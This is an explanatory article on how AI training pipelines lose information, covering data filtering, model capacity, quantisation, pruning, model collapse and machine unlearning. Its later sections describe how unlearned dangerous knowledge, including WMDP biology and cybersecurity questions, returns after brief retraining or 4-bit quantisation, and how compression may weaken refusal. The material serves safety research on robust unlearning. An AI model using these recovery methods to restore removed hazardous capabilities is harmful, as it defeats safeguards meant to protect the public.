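# Irreversible Information Loss in AI Training and Its Effects on Safety

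## What does it mean for a training pipeline to lose information irreversibly?

Irreversible information loss in AI training occurs when a step in building a model discards content that nobody can reconstruct from that step's output alone. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks with millions to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most steps in building a model discard something, either deliberately, as when a developer deletes documents about biological weapons before training, or as a side effect, as when a developer makes the model small enough for a laptop. Both kinds of loss affect safety because a model can lose dangerous knowledge or its trained tendency to decline dangerous requests.

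A loss is irreversible here if no one can undo it using the output alone. Someone who still has the original model, the data or another outside source may be able to undo it.

### From raw data to a compressed model

Developers gather web pages, code, images and other material, then filter the data by deleting documents or tokens they don't want the model to see. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google filters the data for its open Gemma models to remove benchmark questions and to reduce the risk of unsafe output and verbatim recitation. Collection also leaves material out, since the Gemma corpus stops at January 2025.

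Pretraining turns a network with random weights into a base model by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the corpus. The base model retains patterns and many facts from the corpus but loses most of the exact wording.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using a much smaller set of example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage, and the refusal rate is the share of such requests that it declines. Post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's earlier abilities, so it can damage those abilities. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that training a reasoning model on human preferences improved one measure of how well its answers pleased people but lowered other benchmark scores, which NVIDIA recovered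 by merging versions of the model.

The remaining steps mostly make models smaller. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the chosen texts, so anything in the teacher that those outputs don't reflect can be lost. Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero or deletes whole parts, such as layers. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. The original, or full-precision, model usually has 16 bits per weight, and a quantised copy may have 8, 4 or even about 2.

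The order of these steps varies between real pipelines. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that are distilled from larger teachers over one trillion tokens, then go through post-training and end up as 4-bit copies. For Nemotron Nano 2, NVIDIA pruned first and then distilled to regain the accuracy lost in pruning. Distillation can therefore discard information in one pipeline and recover lost accuracy in another.

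### Lossy steps and the data processing inequality

A step is lossy when it maps different inputs to the same output. For example, if quantisation rounds both 0.31 and 0.34 to 0.3, the original value can't be recovered from the 0.3 alone. Pruning sets both 0.02 and −0.01 to zero. A filter produces identical output from two document collections that differ only in what it deletes. Zip compression, by contrast, exploits redundancy to make a file smaller, and the original can be recovered exactly. *Lossy and Lossless (L²) Post-training Model Size Compression* (2023) makes the same distinction and classes pruning and quantisation as lossy.

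Information theory measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. For example, a weight that is equally likely to have any of sixteen values has 4 bits of uncertainty. If rounding merges those values into four groups of four, knowing the rounded value leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the original weight and its rounded version is 2 bits.

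The same measure applies to a whole training run. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) treats the trained weights as a random quantity and defines the information they contain about the dataset. This ranges from nothing, when the weights are pure noise, to the full dataset, when the weights have memorised it.

Now suppose that data D yield weights W, and that a compression step computes new weights W′ from W alone. The data processing inequality then holds:

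I(D;W′) ≤ I(D;W)

Processing the weights W into new weights W′ cannot increase the information they carry about the data D. The amount stays the same only if W′ keeps everything W carried about D, which can happen when rounding removes only noise.

The cap applies only to what can be recovered "from W alone". If a developer trains the compressed model further on new documents, or uses samples of the original data during quantisation, information can reach the result without passing through W, and the cap no longer applies. Using the original model again has a similar effect. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA quantised a model to about 2 bits per weight, then trained it on 26 billion tokens to imitate a 16-bit version, which regained some of the lost accuracy. The missing information came from the 16-bit model and the training text, because the rounded weights no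 longer contained it. So whether a loss is irreversible in practice depends on what else the holder of the output has, and a person who downloads only the 2-bit file is less able to reverse the loss than the company that made it.

The data processing inequality also limits the amount of information, which is different from its usefulness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the classical theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and practice against itself. By the classical measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine everything, but the trained network is very useful to anyone with limited computing power. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) shows that simplifying an input before classifying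 it can help, even though this adds no information about the right answer. A compressed model can therefore beat its original on some test without violating the inequality. Information may also remain in a model's weights but be very hard to extract.

### How much of its data a model can keep

Pretraining discards most of the information in its training data, even before any pruning or quantization. To estimate how much is lost, researchers have tried to measure how many bits a model can store per parameter.

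In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had randomly drawn attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, so the total information in the set was known exactly. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random text. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no grammar to learn, and seeing one doesn't help predict another. So if the trained model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits (the code length follows from the probability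 the model assigns to the sequence), the saving must be information stored during training. They added up the savings across each dataset, used larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing, and took that plateau as the model's capacity. They describe it as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights.

The constant is best treated as a rough magnitude, because it evidently depends on what the model stores and how long it trains. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reached 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model, but only 3.04 bits with one-sixteenth as many training steps. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to two-layer networks that only had to memorise random labels, and found about 0.785 bits.

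As a rough estimate, a model with 6.9 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits, or 3.1 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. If its training corpus has 550 billion tokens at 4 bytes each, the corpus is 2.2 terabytes, about seven hundred times what the model can hold.

Text is redundant, so the corpus's real information content is well below 2.2 terabytes, but even if it could be compressed tenfold without loss, it would still be about seventy times the model's estimated capacity. Applying that capacity estimate to 6.9 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues derived it from models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They studied no model above 1.5 billion, and they used their largest ones only to check a related prediction about telling whether a given text was in the training data. A cruder bound avoids the extrapolation. At 16 bits per weight,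 the whole model takes up 13.8 gigabytes and cannot contain more information than that, while the uncompressed corpus is about 160 times larger.

The model may still be able to reproduce more than 3.1 gigabytes of text, because it can also use general rules. A network that has learned the rule for addition, for example, can answer sums it never stored. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual samples until their capacity is full, then hold less about particular samples and more about general patterns. The loss is also uneven. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) notes that some training samples can be recovered almost exactly while others come back badly distorted, and rare content tends to be distorted most.

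*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers publish snapshots from training. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through successive snapshots and estimated how much the model's internal representations reveal about the input tokens and about the tokens that follow. Early in pretraining, the representations came to reveal more about the tokens that follow. Over the much longer remainder, they lost detail about the input and moved towards a theoretical limit, the information bottleneck, at which a representation keeps only what helps prediction. A 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, but the 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase and then drifted away from the limit.

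Despite what the title may suggest, Conklin and colleagues measured information about the text passing through the model at that moment, not how much of the training data remains in the weights, which is the I(D;W) of the inequality. Their result supports the view that training favours useful detail over detail in general, but it does not measure how much a model has forgotten. The wider theory is also disputed. The paper cites earlier studies of simpler networks in which the compression phase depended on a technical design choice, or in which good generalisation did not require it.

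### The amount lost and its importance

The number of bits lost is not enough to predict whether a model's behaviour will change. When Allen-Zhu and Li quantised their models to 8 bits per weight, the models kept all their stored knowledge. At 4 bits, it fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, a loss of about two thirds. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that halving the precision of training from 32 to 16 bits per weight lowered capacity only from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per parameter, so very little of the lost storage had been in use.

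Small amounts of information can matter a lot. Conklin and colleagues report that in two model families, post-training could raise the information that representations carry about which answers people prefer, while hardly changing the representations' overall complexity. Across 47 open models, this preference information predicted benchmark performance better than closeness to the compression limit did (correlations of 0.76 and 0.52). Models that behave the same way can also store quite different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues taught a model three-digit addition in two ways, by having it imitate worked answers and by rewarding its own correct attempts. At equal accuracy, the model trained by imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples.

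Specifying one invented birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data takes about 16 bits, while specifying whether to answer or refuse a request takes one. The comparison is loose because a real model also has to recognise which requests are harmful, but it suggests how compression could alter refusal while leaving results on a test of facts nearly unchanged. Compression could also remove many obscure facts without changing refusal.

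### Suppression and removal, knowledge and propensity

A capability that stops showing in a model's outputs may be suppressed, meaning the weights still encode it, or removed from the weights, meaning the model would have to learn it again. The distinction matters most for unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to stop showing chosen knowledge or skills. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers and policymakers often conflate the goal of removing the effect of certain data from the weights with the goal of keeping certain content out of the outputs.

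The usual standard for removal is an oracle model, one trained from scratch on data without the content in question. *Position* (2026) argues that this standard is necessary and that making a particular output less likely does not show deletion, since the model may still express the same knowledge in paraphrase. But even leaving the data out of training does not guarantee that the capability is absent. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model that never saw a picture of Spiderman might still produce something resembling him, because models generalise.

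Suppressing knowledge is much easier than erasing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Suppression is also a common outcome of unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and could restore much of the supposedly deleted information after most of them. Ordinary tests of a model's outputs miss this because a model that lacks the knowledge and one that encodes it without showing it can give identical answers. Researchers therefore look inside the network or run a relearning test, in which they train the model further on the missing content and see how fast the capability returns.

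The other distinction is between knowledge, which is what a model can state or do, and propensity, which is how it tends to act, such as whether it refuses. A single score can reflect both. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of 201 models from their answers to about 1,300 factual questions. It treats the results for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points of facts that the models could otherwise supply. A model may therefore score low on dangerous facts because it lacks them or because it has a strong propensity to refuse, and a failed refusal brings the danger back only in the second case. Data filtering acts on knowledge and need not change propensity, so a model may still fully explain a filtered-out virology paper that a user pastes into the prompt.

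## Which kinds of content are lost first?

A common claim is that compression makes a model lose the long tail, meaning the many facts, languages and situations that each appear rarely in the data, before its average performance drops. Experiments support this fairly well for rare facts in small language models, but less well for less-used languages. Some of the content that compression damages first is difficult or ambiguous, but not necessarily rare.

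### Image classifiers

The claim became prominent through work on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into its 1,000 classes, and pruned the networks by different amounts during training. They trained 30 networks at each pruning level to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between runs. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it only to 72.6%.

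Pruning harmed some classes more than others. Hooker and colleagues tested whether each class's change in accuracy differed from the average change. It did for 170 classes at 50% pruning and for 637 at 90%, and the classes that did worse fell by much more than the others rose.

Hooker and colleagues then looked for the individual images behind the change. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, about one test image in ten was an exemplar. When 85 people examined a sample of images, they judged that 44% of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images, and they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the exemplars, compared with 9% of the others. Even unpruned networks got only about 40%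 of the exemplars right. Hooker and colleagues describe the exemplars as part of the long tail, but these figures are clearer evidence that the images were difficult than that they were rare.

The study also concluded that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but it based this on a comparison of mild quantisation with severe pruning. One kind of 8-bit rounding significantly affected 119 classes. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same average accuracy, 76.5%, and affected only 68 classes. Counts this low are hard to interpret, because about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance.

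Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain why some groups lose more than others. They define the excessive loss R(a) of a group a as the increase in the network's average error on that group's data after pruning, and prove that

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ‖ + ½ λ(H_a) · ‖θ̄ − θ‖² + smaller terms

Here θ and θ̄ are the weights before and after pruning, so pruning moved them a distance of ‖θ̄ − θ‖, which is the same for every group. The gradient g_a measures how steeply the group's error changes as the weights move, and λ(H_a) measures how sharply that slope can change.

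Training ends near a point where the gradient over all the data is zero, but the groups' gradients only have to cancel when weighted by group size. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be nine times as large as the larger group's, so the same change to the weights can harm the smaller group much more. The second term tends to be larger for groups whose examples lie close to the decision boundary, where the network is unsure of its answer.

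Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that classified face photographs by ethnicity. The largest group, White, made up 42% of the images and the smallest, Others, made up 7%. As they pruned more weights, accuracy on the White group stayed steady or rose, while accuracy on Others started lower and fell drastically. The formula is only an upper bound, so it shows which groups are at risk of a large loss but not how much each will lose.

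### Rare facts in language models

Language models learn rare facts weakly to begin with. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the causes, explains that a rare fact produces few and erratic updates to the weights, and a model can often reduce its training error more by predicting a likely generic continuation than by learning it. The survey adds that standard methods of generating text cut off low-probability tokens. This can suppress a correct but rare answer without removing it from the weights. Recall of rare facts also depends on model size. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall.

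*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that compression harms a model's recall of facts more than its ability to find answers in the prompt. The study quantised activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text, to 4 bits in four models of about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Perplexity, an average measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6–16% at the best settings. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by 10–23% when the models had to answer from memory, but by at most 6% when a short passage in the prompt contained the answer.

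To test whether the lost facts were rare, the researchers checked which questions the other three original models could answer. Quantised models lost answers six to eight times as often when none of the other three could answer the question as when all three could. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact, so rare facts seem to be fragile under any such disturbance. Perplexity correctly ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings by how much they reduced trivia accuracy, but it understated the damage.

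Quantising only the activations does not change the weights, so the missing answers were suppressed and would return if someone ran the same weights with 16-bit activations. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also quantised the weights to 4 bits, which discards information from the quantised copy, and their conclusions held.

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh and Dadwhal (2026) tested 27 weight-quantised models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. The models had to write text containing a given word and define the word in one sentence. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could often still write a word that they could no longer define. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions, though a few quantised copies became unusable.

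Writing a word that the prompt supplies is easier than defining it, so this gap alone doesn't show that rarity matters. Singh and Dadwhal therefore added 100 common words. Losses were larger for the rare words than for the common ones in all eight models they compared, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

Low precision during training can also stop a model from learning rare facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained models of up to about 100 million parameters on invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done, but varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Some models did most of their calculations at 16 bits and others at a simulated 4 bits. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their average error on new text was only about 0.5% higher. When the biographies made up a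 small part of a collection of web text, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and their average error was about 2% higher.

The average error barely changed because common facts dominate it. Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal groups, seen 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The most common group alone supplied half of all the tokens that stated facts, and a model that has already learned those facts has little error left on them. Reducing the average error can therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. For example, an adapted version of a published 4-bit training recipe closed 60% of the gap in average error but only 42% of the gap in exposures.

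The 4-bit models learned more slowly but didn't erase anything. Training on each fact more times would close the gap, but some facts appear only a few times in the corpus.

### Less-used languages

The results for languages are mixed. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantisation and distillation, found that compression hurt performance in other languages more than in English. A quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 99.9 on the study's knowledge measure but 90.1 on its multilingual measure. A pruned version scored 83.7 and 68.2. The difference was smaller for another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Performance did not consistently fall more in the languages with the least training data than in better-resourced ones, contrary to what a simple account based on rarity would predict.

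*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) examined a common family of quantisation methods that use sample text to decide which weights need the most precision. It found that using English sample text did not cause a disproportionate loss in other languages. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) found that, across Arabic, English and Indic languages such as Kannada, 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation largely maintained accuracy but aggressive pruning reduced it significantly.

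One possible explanation is that a less-used language may still supply millions of words of training text, with its grammar recurring in every sentence, while an obscure fact may appear only ten times. Another is that models may score so low in some languages before compression that compression can't lower their scores much. These studies don't establish either explanation, but both are reasons not to assume that results on rare facts also hold for languages.

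### Model collapse

Rare content can also disappear through model collapse, the deterioration that occurs over several generations when developers train each new model on the outputs of earlier ones. Rare content tends to disappear first because a limited sample of those outputs may not contain it.

For example, suppose an item has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a developer draws 10,000 samples. The probability that none of them contains the item is

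(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

A model that learns only the frequencies in this sample gives the item a probability of zero. It never generates the item, so no later model trained only on such samples can recover it. If the item appears exactly once, the new model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 again, and the next sample has another 37% chance of missing it. Allowing for samples that contain the item more than once, the chance that the chain has lost it is about 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 84% after ten.

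The data processing inequality applies to such a chain, because each model receives information about the original data only through the previous model's output.

Common items are much less likely to be lost. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that an item found λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). An item that occurs 100 times therefore has more than a 99.99% chance of surviving ten rounds. The proof applies to simple models that only count frequencies. A neural network can generalise, so it might produce a rare sentence that was missing from its training sample. However, it could recover an arbitrary fact, such as a birth date, only by luck.

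*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed for a similar model that a chain with no fresh data eventually collapses completely and can produce only one token in a given context. The researchers consider this a worst case that is unlikely in practice. If developers include the original data in every round, the chain can avoid complete collapse as long as the amount of generated data stays below a limit. The results suggest that developers should use considerably less generated data than real data.

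Developers can also keep all earlier data and add each model's output to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Kazdan and colleagues for models that fit a bell curve to their data. If each round's samples replace the old ones, the curve's variance shrinks to zero. If each round instead adds 200 samples to the old ones, the formula in that result implies that the curve keeps about 99% of its original variance on average, however many rounds follow.

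Larger samples help too, as Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. In their simplest example, each round estimates an average from data with a variance of 1. If each round uses n samples, the variance of the estimate after T rounds is T/n, which grows without limit. If the sample size starts at n and doubles each round, the variance never exceeds 2/n. But a larger sample can't restore an item whose probability has already fallen to zero, because the last model no longer produces it.

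Avoiding full collapse doesn't guarantee that a particular kind of rare content survives. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to forecast such losses. They retrained small generators for six rounds on sets of 128 examples that mixed fresh real data with the previous model's output, some of it with added noise. Running all six rounds for every possible mixture would take a lot of computation, so they measured how different numbers of rare examples affect a single round of training and used this to calculate how the numbers would change over six rounds.

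For nine of ten simple generators of two-dimensional data, the forecasts of the probability of loss were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept drifting between rounds, the error was 16.4 points. Another test used small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had scattered the typical bags and pushed other images into the bag category, so a count of bags would not have revealed the loss. These were small image generators, and it isn't clear how well the method would work for language models.

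### Filters and narrow references

Filtering can remove the protection that accumulated data provides against losing diversity. Qiao and colleagues modelled an institution that generates data, keeps only the samples closest to a reference and adds them to its existing collection. A hospital, for example, might judge generated patient records against its own patients, who aren't representative of patients elsewhere. In the model, variance shrinks to zero even though the real data stay in the collection, because they become an ever smaller share of it. Diversity falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In the study's experiments, references that combine information from several institutions reduced this loss.

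Filters for quality and toxicity in web text could have a similar flaw. If a developer scores pages by their resemblance to encyclopaedia articles or published books, good writing in a minority dialect may score badly because those sources contain little of it. A toxicity filter may also delete harmless pages if it classifies ordinary dialect words as offensive. This is an inference, since Qiao and colleagues studied the selection of generated samples and did not test web-text filters. A developer could check a filter by comparing how often it deletes harmless text in different dialects. The comparison requires the unfiltered collection, because the filtered one contains no record of what was deleted.

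### Post-training and plain text

An average measure gets worse in post-training. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compares open models by how well they compress text. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits per token to compress it. The score also accounts for how much computation the model uses.

For Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.176 in the base model to 0.160 after post-training. By Yuan and colleagues' formula, this is an increase from about 2.6 to 3.2 bits per token. Including instruction data in pretraining had made almost no difference to the score, so the decline came from the later training. Yuan and colleagues also found declines in other model families. They attribute the more severe declines in the latest models to more advanced reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers).

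The decline may be reversible, because worse predictions don't prove that the model has lost what it knew about ordinary text. Post-training may instead lead it to expect a conversation, or make it too confident in its preferred next token. Another test in the same paper measured the effect of overconfidence alone by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities without altering its weights. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the change raised the prediction loss from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, and resetting the temperature would completely reverse the increase.

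If post-training sharpens probabilities in a similar way, a higher temperature would recover part of the loss, and further training on plain text might recover more. Yuan and colleagues did not try either remedy on post-trained models, so how much of the loss is reversible remains unknown.

### Rare situations and safety

Average scores give the least weight to rare situations. Suppose 1% of the questions in a test concern rare situations, and compression cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%. The overall score falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

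Hooker and colleagues tested part of this concern directly. Their pruned image classifiers were more sensitive than unpruned ones to images that were blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted, and to natural photographs that tend to mislead classifiers. The effect grew with the amount of pruning. Compressed language models may also behave less safely in rare situations, but this is an inference, because the language-model experiments described here tested facts, word meanings and text prediction rather than safety behaviour.

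The fragility of rare facts could also make a model safer in some respects, since detailed dangerous knowledge is often obscure and compression might remove it early. Refusal may be less likely to be lost than an obscure fact because post-training reinforces it with many examples. But refusal of an unusual kind of harmful request may depend on very few of those examples, and could be lost as easily as the rare facts.

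## Is a capability that a model no longer shows gone, or only hidden?

Most unlearning methods leave the capability in the weights. A little further training, sometimes on unrelated text, has restored supposedly deleted knowledge in language models, and so has rounding their weights to 4 bits. Some methods published in 2026 resist recovery much better, but that doesn't prove that they remove the capability completely.

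### The relearning test

How quickly a model learns the missing content in a relearning test is by itself weak evidence of whether the content was hidden, because any model with enough capacity can learn it eventually. If a model learns Korean within 500 training steps, it may have had hidden knowledge of Korean, or 500 steps may be enough for any model of that size.

We can distinguish these cases by comparing the unlearned model with the oracle model, which had the same training but never saw the content. If the unlearned model learns faster than the oracle from the same data, it has probably kept something that helps. If both learn equally fast, the test shows no sign of retained knowledge.

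An oracle also shows how much a model can guess. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on news articles. The original model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget, and the oracle, which had never trained on those articles, scored 33.1. An unlearned model that scores 33 may therefore have kept nothing from them.

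The test can show that knowledge remains but not that it is gone, because a failure to recover a capability shows only that the methods tried did not work. Unlearning may have damaged the network so that it learns everything slowly, and some methods are designed to obstruct further training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested a model protected by one such method, RepNoise. After they tried many learning rates (the size of each training step) and training lengths, the model did as well as the original did after the same kind of training. A less thorough search could have made it look as if the knowledge had been removed.

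### Training on some facts and testing on others

Building an oracle for a large model requires another full pretraining run, so researchers often don't have one. Deeb and Roger did without one by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others.

They started from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those that would have resulted if the other year had been correct. In the notation of mutual information, with θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, this means

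I(U(θ);Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover facts that a model had been trained to forget. They collected facts that were as independent of one another as possible, divided them into five groups of 157 questions, and trained the model to forget all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened shouldn't teach a model when an unrelated event happened, so any improvement on the fifth group must come from knowledge already in the weights.

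The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse while still predicting other text well. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever it processes the unwanted material. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger mainly considered versions that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

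The measure of success was the recovery rate, which is the retrained model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The three sets of questions covered the dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge and WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Retraining still recovered much of the knowledge about dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

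Two further experiments support this interpretation. In the first, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never learned. Its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught it little about them. In the second, they built a model whose knowledge was certain to be only hidden. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

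The results differed for birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning and then unlearned in the ordinary way. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that has lost everything can still guess one answer in four correctly, so a rate that low may mean that little or nothing remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. Benchmarks that test unlearning on invented facts taught in fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well it would work on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

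Retraining can restore a model's knowledge of a subject without including any of the forgotten facts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) made two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters forget biology, then trained them on general web text. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on biology questions before unlearning and 11.7% or 13.6% afterwards, depending on the method. After training on web text, it scored 71.3% or 69.5%. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for complete recovery. Web text contains some biology, but probably too little to teach the subject from scratch in so short a time.

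The scores after unlearning were already suspicious because they were below the 25% or so that guessing would give. The models often gave no answer, but when they did answer, they were right more often than chance. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning added a filter that blocks answers but did not remove the underlying information.

### What later methods have changed

Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out facts for RMU and for the strongest combination of methods the paper reports.

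| Questions | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after retraining | Best combination, before retraining | Best combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The best combination also did little damage to the model's other capabilities. In the cybersecurity experiment, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.1% to 64.7%, compared with 52.8% after RMU.

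Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to changing different directions in the model's activations. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in these activations, and many different facts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these shared directions, so retraining on a few facts can reverse the change for all of them. Such retraining often undid more than 90% of the unlearning. The new method, Minor Component Unlearning, leaves the dominant directions out of its objective, so it changes the many minor directions, which hold details of particular facts.

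Their theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in the second.

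This explains why the knowledge is harder to recover, but it does not show whether it is gone. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because learning to reveal some facts would not help to reveal the others. A method that moves its changes into directions specific to particular facts may come close to this. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining on other facts could not reliably restore the minor directions. If they are right, the method would protect strongly against this kind of recovery, but a different approach might still recover information from the weights.

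It would help to compare relearning with an oracle, a model trained only on the data to be kept, but Xiao and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Spectral Unlearning*. One of their methods stayed close to the oracle, while knowledge unlearned with RMU rebounded. Their main experiments used models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and facts about fictional authors, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. Based on Deeb and Roger's results, such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

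### Matching an oracle's outputs

Many unlearning methods try to make a model answer as if it had never seen the unwanted data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfect success at this would be enough to remove the capability. They let the unlearned model directly copy an oracle, meaning a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Real developers don't have such an oracle to copy.

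In the language version, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion tokens of Korean, with the aim of making it forget Korean but keep English. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic version, they trained the original model on equations and word problems covering all four operations, mixed with English text. The aim was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For the oracle, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

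Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to give the same probabilities as the oracle, on both the material to keep and the material to forget. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given context it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

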